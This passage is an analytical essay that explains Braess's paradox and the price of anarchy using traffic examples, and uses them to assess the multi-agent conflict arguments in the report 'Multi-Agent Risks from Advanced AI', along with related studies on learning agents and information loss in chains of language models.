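# Braess's Paradox and the Price of Anarchy in "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI"

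## What the price of anarchy and Braess's paradox measure

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies the ways groups of AI agents can fail. It also argues that aligning each agent with its own user will not prevent conflict where the users' interests diverge. The report's prose names neither the price of anarchy nor Braess's paradox, but both formalize its recurring idea that agents each choosing well for themselves can together produce an outcome that is bad for all of them.

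Both ideas grew out of the study of congested networks, where many users share roads or cables and each user's choice slows down the others. The price of anarchy measures how much users lose as a group by choosing for themselves. One way they can lose is Braess's paradox, in which adding an optional road makes everyone's journey longer.

### Equilibrium and its price

Suppose 4,000 drivers want to get from a start to an end. One route passes through town A and the other through town B. The road from the start to A takes x/100 minutes, where x is the number of cars on it, and the road from A to the end takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic. The route through B reverses this order, with a fixed 45 minutes to B and then x/100 minutes to the end.

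If 2,000 drivers take each route, every journey lasts 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A driver who switches becomes car number 2,001 on the other variable road and arrives a hundredth of a minute later, so nobody switches. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Because this definition considers only one agent changing at a time, an equilibrium can leave all the agents worse off than if several of them had changed together.

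The usual measure of the arrangement as a whole is the social cost, which is the sum of all agents' costs. When agents receive payoffs instead, the sum is their welfare. Here, 4,000 drivers each take 65 minutes, so the social cost is 4,000 × 65 = 260,000 driver-minutes. No other split of the drivers gives a lower total, because an uneven split slows more people on the crowded road than it speeds up on the emptier one.

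Not every equilibrium is this efficient. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, proposed a measure of how much performance the internet loses because no authority directs its traffic. Their measure, which they called the coordination ratio, is the social cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable social cost. It is now known as the price of anarchy, a name that Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, credit to Papadimitriou. A value of 1, as on the two routes above, means that even the worst equilibrium has the lowest achievable social cost.

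Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the worst equilibrium because they wanted to know how much could be lost without any coordination. Earlier work had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, which already assumes some implicit coordination. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004), in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, later called the ratio for the best equilibrium the price of stability. It measures the loss that remains when somebody can propose an arrangement to everyone but cannot enforce it.

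The smallest example in Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou shows how the price of stability and the price of anarchy can differ. Two users each have one unit of work to send over one of two identical links, and a user's delay equals the total load on the link it picks. If they take different links, each has a delay of 1 and neither gains by switching. In another equilibrium, each user picks a link by tossing a fair coin. They pick the same link half the time, so each has an expected delay of 1.5, and neither can do better because both links have the same expected delay when the other user picks at random. The price of stability is therefore 1 and the price of anarchy is 3/2. (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou measured social cost by the expected load on the busiest link, but here the sum of delays gives the same ratio.) This is a common-interest setting, one in which all agents rank outcomes identically,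 yet the users can still end up in the worse equilibrium.

### A free road that costs fifteen minutes

Suppose a link opens from A to B that takes no time to cross. A driver on the old route through A can now take it to B and finish on the other variable road, for about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes instead of 65. Others follow and the variable roads fill up, but even with all 4,000 cars on it, a variable road takes only 40 minutes, while a fixed road takes 45. The variable road is therefore faster than the fixed one on both halves of the journey, whatever the other drivers do. All 4,000 drivers end up on the same route and take 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, and anyone who returns to an old route takes 85.

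This is Braess's paradox, in which adding an option makes the equilibrium worse for everyone. The drivers could still have the 65-minute journey if they all ignored the link. But each driver would prefer to use the link while the others ignore it, so this is a mixed-motive setting, one in which agents' objectives partly agree and partly conflict. The 80-minute outcome is also off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

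There is only one equilibrium here, so the price of stability equals the price of anarchy, and a helpful announcement would change nothing. Roughgarden and Tardos show more generally that all equilibria have the same total cost when a network has very many users, each with a very small share of the traffic, and delays rise continuously with traffic. The coin-tossing users need only agree on who takes which link, whereas the drivers need a change to their costs or options, such as tolls or a barrier across the link.

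The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published the paradox in 1968, and an English version appeared as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005). His network has the same shape as the one above, but it carries six units of traffic, and the new link raises everyone's travel time from 83 to 92. According to *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020), Braess was 29 when he began thinking about the problem after a seminar talk, and he did not know the theory of traffic equilibrium developed by others in the 1950s.

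The effect also occurs without drivers. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a device by Cohen and Horowitz in which a weight hangs from two springs joined by a short, taut string, with two slack strings alongside. Cutting the short string makes the weight rise. The equations are the same as those of the road network, with force in place of traffic, length in place of time, and the short string in place of the free link.

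### Two ratios that are easy to confuse

The Braess ratio compares the equilibrium travel time with the link to the equilibrium travel time without it. In the example it is 80/65, or about 1.23. The price of anarchy compares the equilibrium with the link to the best routing a planner could impose on the same network, also with the link. That routing differs slightly from the original 65-minute arrangement.

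Let z drivers use the link and the rest divide evenly between the old routes. Each variable road then carries (4,000 + z)/2 cars, and the social cost is

(4,000 + z)²/200 + 45 × (4,000 − z).

This is lowest at z = 500. The planner sends 500 drivers over the link and 1,750 along each original route, so each variable road carries 2,250 cars and takes 22.5 minutes. The 500 drivers who use the link take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 take 67.5, an average of 64.69. The price of anarchy is 80/64.69, or about 1.24.

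The optimal plan puts 2,250 cars on each variable road because, at that point, an extra car adds 45 minutes to total travel time, the same as on the fixed road. A driver who joins a variable road carrying x cars spends x/100 minutes on it and delays each of those cars by a hundredth of a minute, so the extra car adds 2x/100 minutes in total. Roughgarden and Tardos show that an optimal plan differs from an equilibrium essentially because it counts the delay to other drivers, which selfish drivers ignore. A driver's own time on the variable road would not reach 45 minutes until it carried 4,500 cars, and there are only 4,000 drivers.

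The two benchmarks are only a third of a minute apart on average, but moving from 65 minutes for everyone to the planner's optimum means that 3,500 people each travel two and a half minutes longer so that 500 can each save twenty. Both arrangements are on the Pareto frontier. The unequal one has a lower social cost only because social cost is the total of everyone's minutes, so anyone who uses the price of anarchy as a standard accepts that kind of trade. The Braess ratio doesn't require accepting it, because it compares two outcomes in which all drivers have the same travel time.

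With the same traffic before and after, the Braess ratio can never exceed the price of anarchy on the enlarged network, because the planner can always leave the link empty and copy the old equilibrium. The two can be equal, as they are in the four-car version of this network on which Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, trained simulated drivers. They give 80/65 as the price of anarchy that selfish learners reach, which is right for four indivisible cars. The ideal plan would put half a car on the link, but putting a whole car there is worse than leaving the link empty.

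### The paradox depends on the traffic

Whether the link helps drivers, slows them down or goes unused depends on how many there are. Without the link, N drivers take N/200 + 45 minutes each. With it, if there are no more than 4,500 drivers, everybody uses it and takes N/50 minutes. The two times are equal at 3,000 drivers, so the link helps when there are fewer than that.

With more than 4,500 drivers, a variable road would take longer than 45 minutes if everyone used it. Some drivers therefore go back to the fixed roads, leaving 4,500 cars on each variable road, and every journey takes 90 minutes. Journeys stay at 90 minutes until there are 9,000 drivers, when they would also take 90 minutes without the link. Beyond 9,000, the variable roads are slower than the fixed ones even with nobody on the link, so drivers don't use it. The link therefore makes journeys longer when there are between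 3,000 and 9,000 drivers.

| Drivers | Equilibrium without link (min) | Equilibrium with link (min) | Best plan with link, average (min) | Braess ratio | Price of anarchy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 55 | 40 | 40 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 | 56.25 | 1 | 1.07 |
| 4,000 | 65 | 80 | 64.69 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| 4,500 | 67.5 | 90 | 67.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 90 | 75 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
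| 9,000 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 1 | 1 |

With 3,000 drivers, everyone's journey takes the same time with or without the link, yet the price of anarchy is above 1. Selfish choice wastes time here even though Braess's paradox doesn't occur, so finding that an equilibrium is inefficient doesn't establish that removing an option would help.

Braess's own paper already shows that the link's effect depends on demand. Braess and colleagues work the example at flows of 2, 6 and 20, and the link does harm only at 6. Pas and Principio (1997), in *Braess' paradox*, proved that on a network of this shape the paradox occurs only within an intermediate range of demand. Nagurney and Nagurney give the range for Braess's numbers as 2.58 to 8.89.

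All of this assumes a fixed number of travellers. Levinson (2026), in *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand*, also used Braess's network but let the number of travellers fall as journeys get slower. In the default case, adding the link raises travel time from 70.14 to 80.00 and cuts traffic from 3.66 to 3.33. The link raised travel time in 97 of the 143 combinations of demand settings Levinson scanned. That share depends on the settings chosen, so it is weak evidence of how common the paradox is elsewhere. Steinberg and Zangwill (1983), in *The Prevalence of Braess' Paradox*, studied the question more generally and concluded, under assumptions they thought reasonable, that a new route is about as likely to produce the paradox as not.

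Evidence from real streets is suggestive at best. Nagurney and Nagurney collect cases in which traffic improved after a closure, including 42nd Street in New York on Earth Day 1990 and a new street in Stuttgart that the city closed again. They also note that it is hard to control demand and measure travel times on real roads. Traffic may improve after a closure simply because some drivers stay home, rather than because of Braess's paradox.

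### How large the loss can get

The worst entry in the table, 4/3, is also the worst possible for travel times of this type. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 on any network where every road's travel time has the form ax + b, with a and b nonnegative, and each user is a negligible part of the traffic. The Braess ratio cannot exceed the price of anarchy, so a new road can lengthen the total travel time by at most a third.

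The proof can be illustrated with the 4,500 drivers, who spend a total of 405,000 minutes travelling at equilibrium. If only half of them travelled, in the same proportions along the same routes, an extra car on a road would add 2a(x/2) + b minutes to the total. This equals the road's ordinary travel time at full load, ax + b, so the half-sized flow is optimal for its size. Such a flow always takes at least a quarter of the original total, and here it takes exactly a quarter, 101,250 minutes. However the planner rearranges the traffic, the other 2,250 drivers each add on average at least the time an extra car adds at half load, which is the 90 minutes of the original equilibrium. Together they add at least 202,500 minutes, so any plan for all 4,500 drivers takes at least 303,750 minutes, three quarters of the equilibrium total. That is 67.5 minutes each, exactly the travel time with the link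 closed.

The limit depends on both conditions. With the two coin-tossing users, delays are linear, but the price of anarchy is 3/2, above the limit, because each user is half the traffic.

The price of anarchy has no upper bound if travel times can be nonlinear in traffic. Take two parallel roads, one that always takes an hour and one that takes x^p hours, where x is the share of drivers on it. The second road is never slower than the first, so at equilibrium everybody takes it and spends an hour. With p = 1, the planner splits the drivers evenly, the average falls to three quarters of an hour, and the ratio is 4/3 again. With p = 1,000, sending just one driver in a hundred down the first road cuts the average to about 36 seconds. The ratio grows without limit as p increases.

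Real congestion lies somewhere between. Transport planners often use a cost function with a term in the fourth power of the flow, for which the formula that Roughgarden and Tardos report for polynomial costs gives a limit of about 2.15. For arbitrary continuous costs that never fall as traffic grows, they show instead that selfish drivers never spend more total time than an ideal planner would need to route twice as many drivers.

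## When greater capability makes the shared outcome worse

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination, their word for failures to cooperate among agents with the same objective, to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. A footnote adds that conflict and collusion may go the other way. (Conflict is their word for any mixed-motive outcome off the Pareto frontier, and collusion their word for cooperation that is undesirable.) In both, the agents' objectives pull against the desired outcome, so abler agents may do more damage. This is as close as they come to Braess's paradox. Combined with two other passages, the footnote yields an argument about conflict:

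1. In a mixed-motive setting, what pays each actor can differ from what is good for the group.
2. Technical, legal and social barriers, and the limited number and abilities of human beings, keep people from acting fully on such incentives.
3. Advanced AI lowers those barriers, and competition gives each actor a reason to use it.
4. More capable AI may therefore leave the whole group worse off.

The steps of this argument come from the footnote, a discussion of social dilemmas, and a remark on governance that many social processes work only because of human limits. Hammond and colleagues do not lay the argument out this way. The "may" in the conclusion is needed because removing a barrier to selfish behaviour often does no harm. For example, the free road in Braess's network helps everyone when traffic is light.

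### Lowering the cost of an option

Most of the barriers in this argument discourage an action rather than prohibit it. For example, anyone could always telephone every restaurant in town, but it was too much trouble. Braess's paradox, by contrast, is usually explained with a road that is either open or closed.

The difference does not matter much. Suppose the link in the 4,000-driver example takes c minutes to cross. If c is 25 or more, no driver gains by using it, because 20 + 25 + 20 is no better than the old 65. As c falls below 25, drivers move onto the link until a variable road plus the crossing takes as long as a fixed road, which is 45 minutes. Each variable road then takes 45 − c minutes, and every journey takes 90 − c. Each minute cut from the crossing therefore adds a minute to every journey, up to 85 minutes when c is 5. At that point all the drivers are using the link, and a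 faster crossing shortens their journeys, but only to 80 minutes.

With 2,000 drivers, the same improvement first lengthens journeys from 55 minutes to 65, then shortens them to 40. Making a shortcut faster can thus slow everyone down at first but still benefit them once it is fast enough. Anyone arguing that greater capability makes things worse therefore has to specify how far capability increases.

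The restaurant example in Hammond and colleagues fits this pattern fairly well. An AI assistant reserves a table everywhere within minutes, and its user picks one later and cancels the rest. Suppose a hundred diners want a hundred tables at ten restaurants. If ten diners each hold a table at all ten, the other ninety find nothing until the cancellations come in. Each diner does better by holding spare tables, whatever the others do. But if nobody knows in advance whose assistant will be fastest, each can expect to be worse off than when booking took effort, as in Braess's paradox. If the same few assistants always win the race, their users gain while others lose, and the example is one of ordinary overuse. Either way, the stakes are very low, as Hammond and colleagues say, and restaurants can again discourage spare bookings by charging for cancellations, much as a toll discourages driving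 on a busy road.

Their other example is an assistant that keeps switching its user to the best product or service, which they suggest could destabilize finance, for instance by causing a bank run. This example is less like Braess's paradox. In the standard account of a bank run, a depositor is safe staying put as long as most others do, so there is a good equilibrium as well as a bad one. Fast switching makes the bad one quicker to reach, but depositors are still more like the two coin-tossing users, whom an announcement could help, than like the drivers. To get Braess's paradox, moving the money would have to pay even when everyone else stays, and the instability would have to cost savers more than they gain in interest. Hammond and colleagues don't try to show either.

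"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" also warns that companies' agents could exploit roads, communication networks or natural resources until only a few powerful actors have access. This is overuse of a shared resource, like overfishing. Unlike the drivers in Braess's paradox, the agents gain no new kind of option, only the means to take more, and the powerful few benefit. The remedy is also different. Closing the link returns all 4,000 drivers to a 65-minute trip, but a fishery needs a catch limit because closing it would leave nobody with fish.

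Greater capability could also reduce conflict. Hammond and colleagues grant that AI systems might search more widely for settlements, monitor agreements or mediate, and they say they almost entirely neglect the benefits of multi-agent systems, including help with cooperation. They respond that AI systems able to solve human conflicts might have more complex ones of their own, just as adults can stop children fighting and still fight each other. The worry is reasonable, but the analogy doesn't show which effect is larger.

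### Better predictions, worse service

The restaurant and the bank are thought experiments. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) is the best source among the works cited for a proof that technical progress can lower welfare at equilibrium. In its model, several companies offer predictions to the same users, and each company wants as many users as possible. Each company chooses a rule that turns what it knows about a user into a prediction. Each user goes to a company whose prediction is right for them, picking at random if there is a tie. The Bayes risk, which is the lowest error rate a single company could achieve with the companies' shared data, measures the quality of that data.

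Suppose three companies compete for users, 60% of whom need the answer 1 and 40% the answer 0, and the data don't show which users need which. Two companies offer 1 and get 30% of the users each, while the third offers 0 and gets 40%. No company would gain users by switching its answer. Every user finds a correct answer at one of the companies, even though the Bayes risk is 40%.

Better data now divide the users into two equal groups. In the first, 60% need 0 and 40% need 1. In the second, 80% need 1 and 20% need 0. The Bayes risk drops to 30%. The companies still offer different answers to the first group, but all three offer 1 to the second, because a company that switched to 0 would win only 20% of that group instead of a third. The fifth of the second group who need 0, a tenth of all users, therefore cannot get a correct answer from any company.

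Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a general version for two possible answers and m equally reputable companies. If the share of a group that needs the rarer answer is below 1/m, every company gives the more common one, and the people who need the rarer one go unserved. If the share is above 1/m, at least one company gives the rarer answer, and the error is zero. With three companies and a single group, improving the data therefore leaves the error at zero until the minority share falls below a third. The error then jumps to almost a third and declines to zero again as the data become perfect. Partly improving the link was similarly harmful.

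They also simulated the competition on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Three to eight companies trained simple classifiers on image features from one of five older neural networks, and each repeatedly adjusted its classifier to win more users. Better features again sometimes gave users worse results, but with no regular pattern. In a task with two classes, AlexNet features gave users better results than features from the more accurate ResNet50 when there were five or eight companies, but worse results when there were three or four.

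The result needs at least three companies if they are equally reputable. It also assumes that they all work from the same data, compete only through their choice of predictor, not price, and face users who can tell, at least roughly, which company predicts correctly for them. The last assumption matters a lot because a user who can't tell gets no benefit from the company that is right.

This case isn't Braess's paradox, because the companies' market shares always add up to one, so they cannot all lose. Only some users are harmed. The case is still good support for the footnote, since the companies get better at their task and the equilibrium gets worse for users.

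### Nearly identical objectives

Hammond and colleagues, however, cite that paper for a different claim. Under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough", they write that capable, aligned agents with "arbitrarily similar objectives may end up producing arbitrarily disastrous outcomes". The competing companies are not an example of this, because their objectives are alike only in form. Each wants the users for itself, and Hammond and colleagues say elsewhere that two agents wanting the same prize do not share an objective. The loss is also limited. In the two-answer model with equal companies, it never exceeds the Bayes risk, which is the loss users would suffer if a single company served them with the same data.

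The claim has much better support in Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. They study games in which each principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, hands all decisions to one agent. They score the agents on four things:

- Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's, from 0 for opposite to 1 for identical.
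- Individual capability is the share of what an agent could gain, given the others' choices, that it does gain. An agent that always makes its best response scores 1.
- Collective alignment measures how close the agents' preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's welfare. It is 1 when all rank outcomes identically.
- Collective capability measures how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents close by cooperating. Sourbut and colleagues took the idea from the price of anarchy.

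Their proof uses the Traveller's Dilemma. In a familiar version, two travellers each claim between 2 and 100 for lost luggage. The airline pays both the lower claim but, if the claims differ, adds 2 for the traveller who made it and subtracts 2 for the other. Their interests are very close, since their payments never differ by more than 4. But if both claim 100, either can get 101 by claiming 99. The other then does better by claiming 98, and so on until both claim 2, which is the only equilibrium. Each then gets 2 instead of 100, in a game where payments range from 0 to 101.

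As the maximum claim rises, the payments become more alike relative to their size, and the share lost approaches 100%. Sourbut and colleagues show that in the limit, collective alignment reaches 1 while the loss reaches the full range between the worst and the ideal welfare, even though each agent serves its principal and plays perfectly. So the claim is true if "disastrous" means relative to what is at stake in the game, though the absolute loss is small when the luggage is worth little.

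The agents are capable only as individuals, though. Sourbut and colleagues also prove that aligned agents with full individual and collective capability always reach an outcome on their principals' Pareto frontier. Two travellers who could sign a binding agreement would both claim 100. The example also depends on the objectives being close but not identical. If the airline dropped the bonus and penalty, both travellers claiming 100 would be an equilibrium, and the price of stability would be 1.

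Their general bound puts these pieces together. Write w\* for the best achievable average welfare of the agents, w₀ for the welfare of their worst equilibrium, and w₁ for the worst welfare possible when the agents play only as well as they actually do. The principals' loss is then at most

M + r[(w₀ − w₁) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)] + R.

M grows with the misalignment between agents and principals, r converts the agents' welfare into the principals', and CC is collective capability. R is a correction that is zero if the agents' payoffs give the principals' interests the right relative weights. With perfect alignment and perfect individual play, M and w₀ − w₁ are zero. Apart from R, this leaves only the gap that the price of anarchy measures, which shrinks as the agents cooperate more.

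The footnote's claim about capability looks less secure here. Sourbut and colleagues point out that, in a fixed game, better individual play can never lower worst-case welfare. A stricter standard of play only removes possible outcomes, so the worst remaining outcome cannot be worse than before. Greater capability can lower worst-case welfare only by changing the game, for instance by adding a road.

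When both travellers claim 100, each gets just under 99% of what it could gain by changing its claim. Agents content with that may stay there and keep their 100. Perfect agents can't, so they lose the best outcome, while the worst outcome is the same for both kinds of agent. Likewise, drivers who had never noticed the link would lose 15 minutes if they learned about it. In other games, sharper play helps a great deal. Sourbut and colleagues construct one in which tiny mistakes turn an ideal equilibrium into a nearly worthless outcome.

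Their simulations don't show which case is typical. In small random games, the principals' average welfare rose with each of the four scores, including individual capability. But the simulated agents' outcomes were drawn from a range of welfare levels whose top and bottom both rise, by definition, as individual capability improves, so the simulation was very unlikely to show that greater capability does harm.

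### Agents that share their costs

Sourbut and colleagues do not specify how agents become good at cooperating. One method, D3C by Gemp and colleagues, lets agents change their own incentives as they learn. Hammond and colleagues mention it only as an example of "inefficiency penalties".

Each agent divides its loss, such as its travel time, among all the agents including itself. The shares add up to one, so dividing the losses doesn't change their total. Each agent then tries to minimize the sum of the shares it holds, which might be 0.9 of its own loss, 0.3 of a second agent's and 0.5 of a third's. The agents start out almost entirely selfish, each keeping 99% of its own loss.

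Ideally the agents would choose the shares that minimize the price of anarchy, but calculating it requires knowing both the worst equilibrium and the optimum. Gemp and colleagues instead derive an upper bound on it that holds for the small step the agents are about to take, assuming that losses are positive and change smoothly. An agent's part of the bound goes up when its loss is rising, or falling more slowly than its own adjustments should make it fall, which is a sign that the other agents' moves are hurting it. Under the resulting rule, an agent keeps its shares while its loss is falling and changes them when its loss rises. If it can't calculate which change would help, it tries a random one for a while and moves away from it if things get worse.

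On the four-driver version of Braess's network, D3C learners came close to the optimal journey time of 65 minutes, compared with 80 minutes when drivers choose routes selfishly. The method also shortened average journeys across 1,000 randomly generated networks with the paradox. In Cleanup, a game where five agents must keep a river clean so that apples will grow, agents trained only to maximize the group's total reward left all the cleaning to two agents, while D3C agents took turns.

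In the driving example, drivers must share much of their travel times to avoid the worse outcome. Suppose two drivers are on each old route, and one of the four could save 15 minutes by taking the link. This would add 10 minutes to the trip of each driver on the other route. If all four share their times in the same way, the driver stays off the link only if its own time counts for less than 4/13, or about 31%, of what it minimizes. If it weighted all four drivers' times equally, its own would count for 25%.

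Changing routers' goals to avoid Braess's paradox is an old idea. In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (posted in 2011 but written about a decade earlier), Wolpert and Tumer gave each router in a simulated data network a goal designed to serve the whole network. These routers almost always avoided the paradox, while routers that simply sent traffic along the lowest-cost path had costs up to 32% higher. In *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (posted in 2025 but written around 2001), Tao, Baxter and Weaver rewarded every router for short trips by all packets. On Braess's network, the routers learned to leave the extra link empty.

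In each of these experiments, one designer could set the goals or the learning rule of every agent. Hammond and colleagues warn that methods that change agents' objectives or require them all to use the same learning algorithm are unlikely to help when independent, self-interested developers build the agents. D3C does both, and it also requires each agent to broadcast its rewards to the others. Gemp and colleagues try to make joining attractive, and agents in their experiments did better with D3C than without it, but they guarantee outright only that the shared losses add up to the original total. A developer who left out the loss sharing could sell a car that takes the link while the other three cars stay off it. Its owner would get home in 50 minutes, and two of the other drivers would need 75.

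## What equilibrium ratios miss: networks and learning dynamics

The price of anarchy and the Braess ratio describe self-interested agents at equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, mechanisms through which failures arise largely regardless of the agents' incentives. Two of these, network effects and destabilising dynamics, resemble Braess's paradox but fall outside what the ratios describe. Added connections in a network can do harm even when nobody chooses selfishly, and agents with destabilising dynamics may never reach an equilibrium.

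### Harm without selfish choice

AI agents that exchange information, instructions or goods form a network. Hammond and colleagues expect AI to make such networks larger, faster and denser, and they warn that a system that works as intended on its own can still contribute to serious harm in a network.

Errors build up as agents pass information along. "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" illustrates this with an experiment on 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour, and tried to answer the questions from each new version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers at each step is enough to produce that fall, so each rewrite could look acceptable on its own.

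The resemblance to Braess's paradox is only partial, because no rewriter gained anything by dropping a fact. The 4,000 drivers would avoid the 80-minute journey if each cared equally about everyone's travel time, but a rewriter whose only aim was to serve its readers would still make mistakes. Adding a connection from the last rewriter back to the original article could restore the lost facts, so connections are not in themselves the problem.

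The experiment is also dated, since it used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. Its instructions to be funny or to write for teenagers encourage the model to leave out facts, so a wrong answer may mean that a fact is missing rather than false. The test therefore measures lost information better than misinformation.

Newer models still lose information. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, had Gemini 3.0 Flash relay a short news story 100 times, telling it each time to share the important parts. On average, 8.8 of the story's 26 facts survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 relays, and the number then stayed at about nine. A constant loss of 6% per relay would have left almost nothing, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate the decline in the rewriting experiment to longer chains.

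Names and places lasted best, while hedges and supporting details soon disappeared. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found a similar bias when models paraphrased medical text. One Claude 4.5 model made 20% of the examples sound more certain after one pass and 40% after five. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that messages degraded faster along a chain of agents when the agents weren't told to be as accurate as possible.

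A test by Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, is closer to office work. They gave 19 models pairs of edits in which the second undoes the first, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense and merging it again, so a perfect editor would return the original. Each edit took place in a separate session. After 20 edits, GPT-4o's documents scored 14.7 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, while those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, scored 80.9. Newer models thus did much better, but even the three best, all from early 2026, lost a quarter of the content on average. Python code was an exception, and 17 of the 19 models left it intact. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* adds that deployed systems often include checks and human oversight, which these tests mostly left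 out.

The connections between agents can also change, which Hammond and colleagues call network rewiring. AI agents may prefer to deal with other AI agents because they are quicker or cheaper. In trade, this could create many new links between buyers and sellers and suddenly change how the whole network behaves. Rewiring is the network effect closest to Braess's paradox, because each agent can adopt a new link for its own benefit. But Hammond and colleagues don't show that everyone would end up worse off. In another of their examples, the agents don't choose the change, because a developer's update accidentally connects or disconnects huge numbers of them.

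The third concern in "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" is that many agents will run on the same few underlying models and so fail together. Suppose ten agents each fail on 1% of days. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 1 in 10²⁰. If they share a model and always fail together, it is 1 in 100. Both cases average one failure every ten days. Because social cost is a sum, its expected value and any ratio calculated from it are also the same in both cases, unless ten simultaneous failures do more harm than ten separate ones.

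Connections can also expose agents to each other's choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked large populations of language-model agents to recommend unfamiliar songs, with or without a running count of earlier recommendations. Like the Braess ratio, this compares the same situation with and without an extra link. When agents could see the counts, they copied one another, and the results became extreme, unpredictable and less and less related to a song's appeal. The agents were generally far more prone to this than people, and less able to correct it. Again, selfishness doesn't explain the harm, since recommending a song takes nothing from another agent.

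### Drivers who keep changing roads

Feedback of this kind is central to destabilising dynamics. Hammond and colleagues argue that equilibrium is "static" and so of limited use when agents keep adapting to one another. They recommend studying learning dynamics instead, meaning how the agents' strategies change over time. The strategies may settle at an equilibrium, but they may also cycle, jump suddenly or never repeat. Their best-known example of feedback is the flash crash of May 2010, when US stocks lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

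*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) shows how badly learning can go even when the equilibrium is optimal. Suppose N drivers choose between two identical roads, and each car on a road adds a hundredth of a minute to that road's travel time. At equilibrium the drivers split evenly, which also minimizes total travel time, so the price of anarchy is 1 for any N.

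The drivers find their way by a standard learning rule called multiplicative weights update. Each day, the rule cuts a road's share of drivers by a fixed percentage for every minute the road took the day before, then rescales the two shares so that they add up to one. If x is the first road's share today and b its share at equilibrium, its share tomorrow is

x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b))).

The number a measures how strongly the drivers react as a group. It rises with the number of drivers, the steepness of the roads' delays and the speed of learning. If each minute cuts a road's share by 8%, a is about N/600 in this example.

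With 4,000 drivers, the rule leads to an even split. If 60% start on the first road, its share on the following days is 43%, 54%, 47% and 52%, and it settles at half. With more drivers, the same percentage shift puts more cars on the other road and adds more minutes there, so the next correction is larger. Chotibut and colleagues prove that the equilibrium becomes unstable when a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)). For an even split the threshold is 8, or about 4,800 drivers here. Above that number, the drivers overshoot by more each day until they are swinging back and forth between the roads.

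| Drivers | Journey at equilibrium (min) | Long-run split between the roads | Average journey while learning (min) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 20 | 50:50 | 20 |
| 6,000 | 30 | 14:86 one day, 86:14 the next | 45 |
| 12,000 | 60 | 1:99 one day, 99:1 the next | 118 |

With 6,000 drivers, the average journey is 1.5 times as long as under the best plan, which exceeds the 4/3 limit on the price of anarchy for such roads. As the number of drivers grows, the ratio approaches 2, the highest possible on two identical roads.

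The problem doesn't show up in averages over time. In each row of the table, each road carries half the drivers on average, and Chotibut and colleagues prove that with linear delays the average split always equals the equilibrium split. The drivers lose time because, at any given time, most of them are on the crowded road. If V is the variance of the first road's share over time, the average delay is 1 + V/(b(1 − b)) times the optimum. The price of anarchy includes only the first term, 1, because it assumes drivers have settled and V is zero.

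If one road slows down more steeply than the other, the swings can become chaotic. With an equilibrium split of 70:30, rising demand first produces a two-day cycle, then a four-day one, and eventually no repeating pattern. Chotibut and colleagues prove that any uneven equilibrium split leads to chaos at high enough demand. Their definition of chaos requires an uncountable set of starting points, any two of which produce paths that keep coming arbitrarily close and then separating.

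*When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) proves that, for a broad class of networks, the price of anarchy tends to 1, its best possible value, as traffic becomes very heavy. A planner who relied on this ratio would therefore see little cause for concern in heavy traffic, even though learning drivers are most likely to overshoot then.

The result depends on everyone using the same rule and reacting at once to the previous day's journey times on both roads. Some real systems come close to this. Tao and colleagues describe how two internet routers can both detect an idle link, switch to it, congest it and switch back together, which engineers call flapping. If drivers react less and less strongly over time, the inefficiency eventually disappears in theory, but Chotibut and colleagues argue that this could take impractically long in a large population, and that the swings never stop if the number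 of drivers grows fast enough.

More capable agents might escape the simplest of these traps. With 12,000 drivers, anyone who spotted the two-day pattern could take the empty road and arrive in under a minute instead of two hours. If enough drivers did so, the pattern would break. But if they all ran on the same model and made the same prediction, they would crowd the other road.

### Sudden shifts between equilibria

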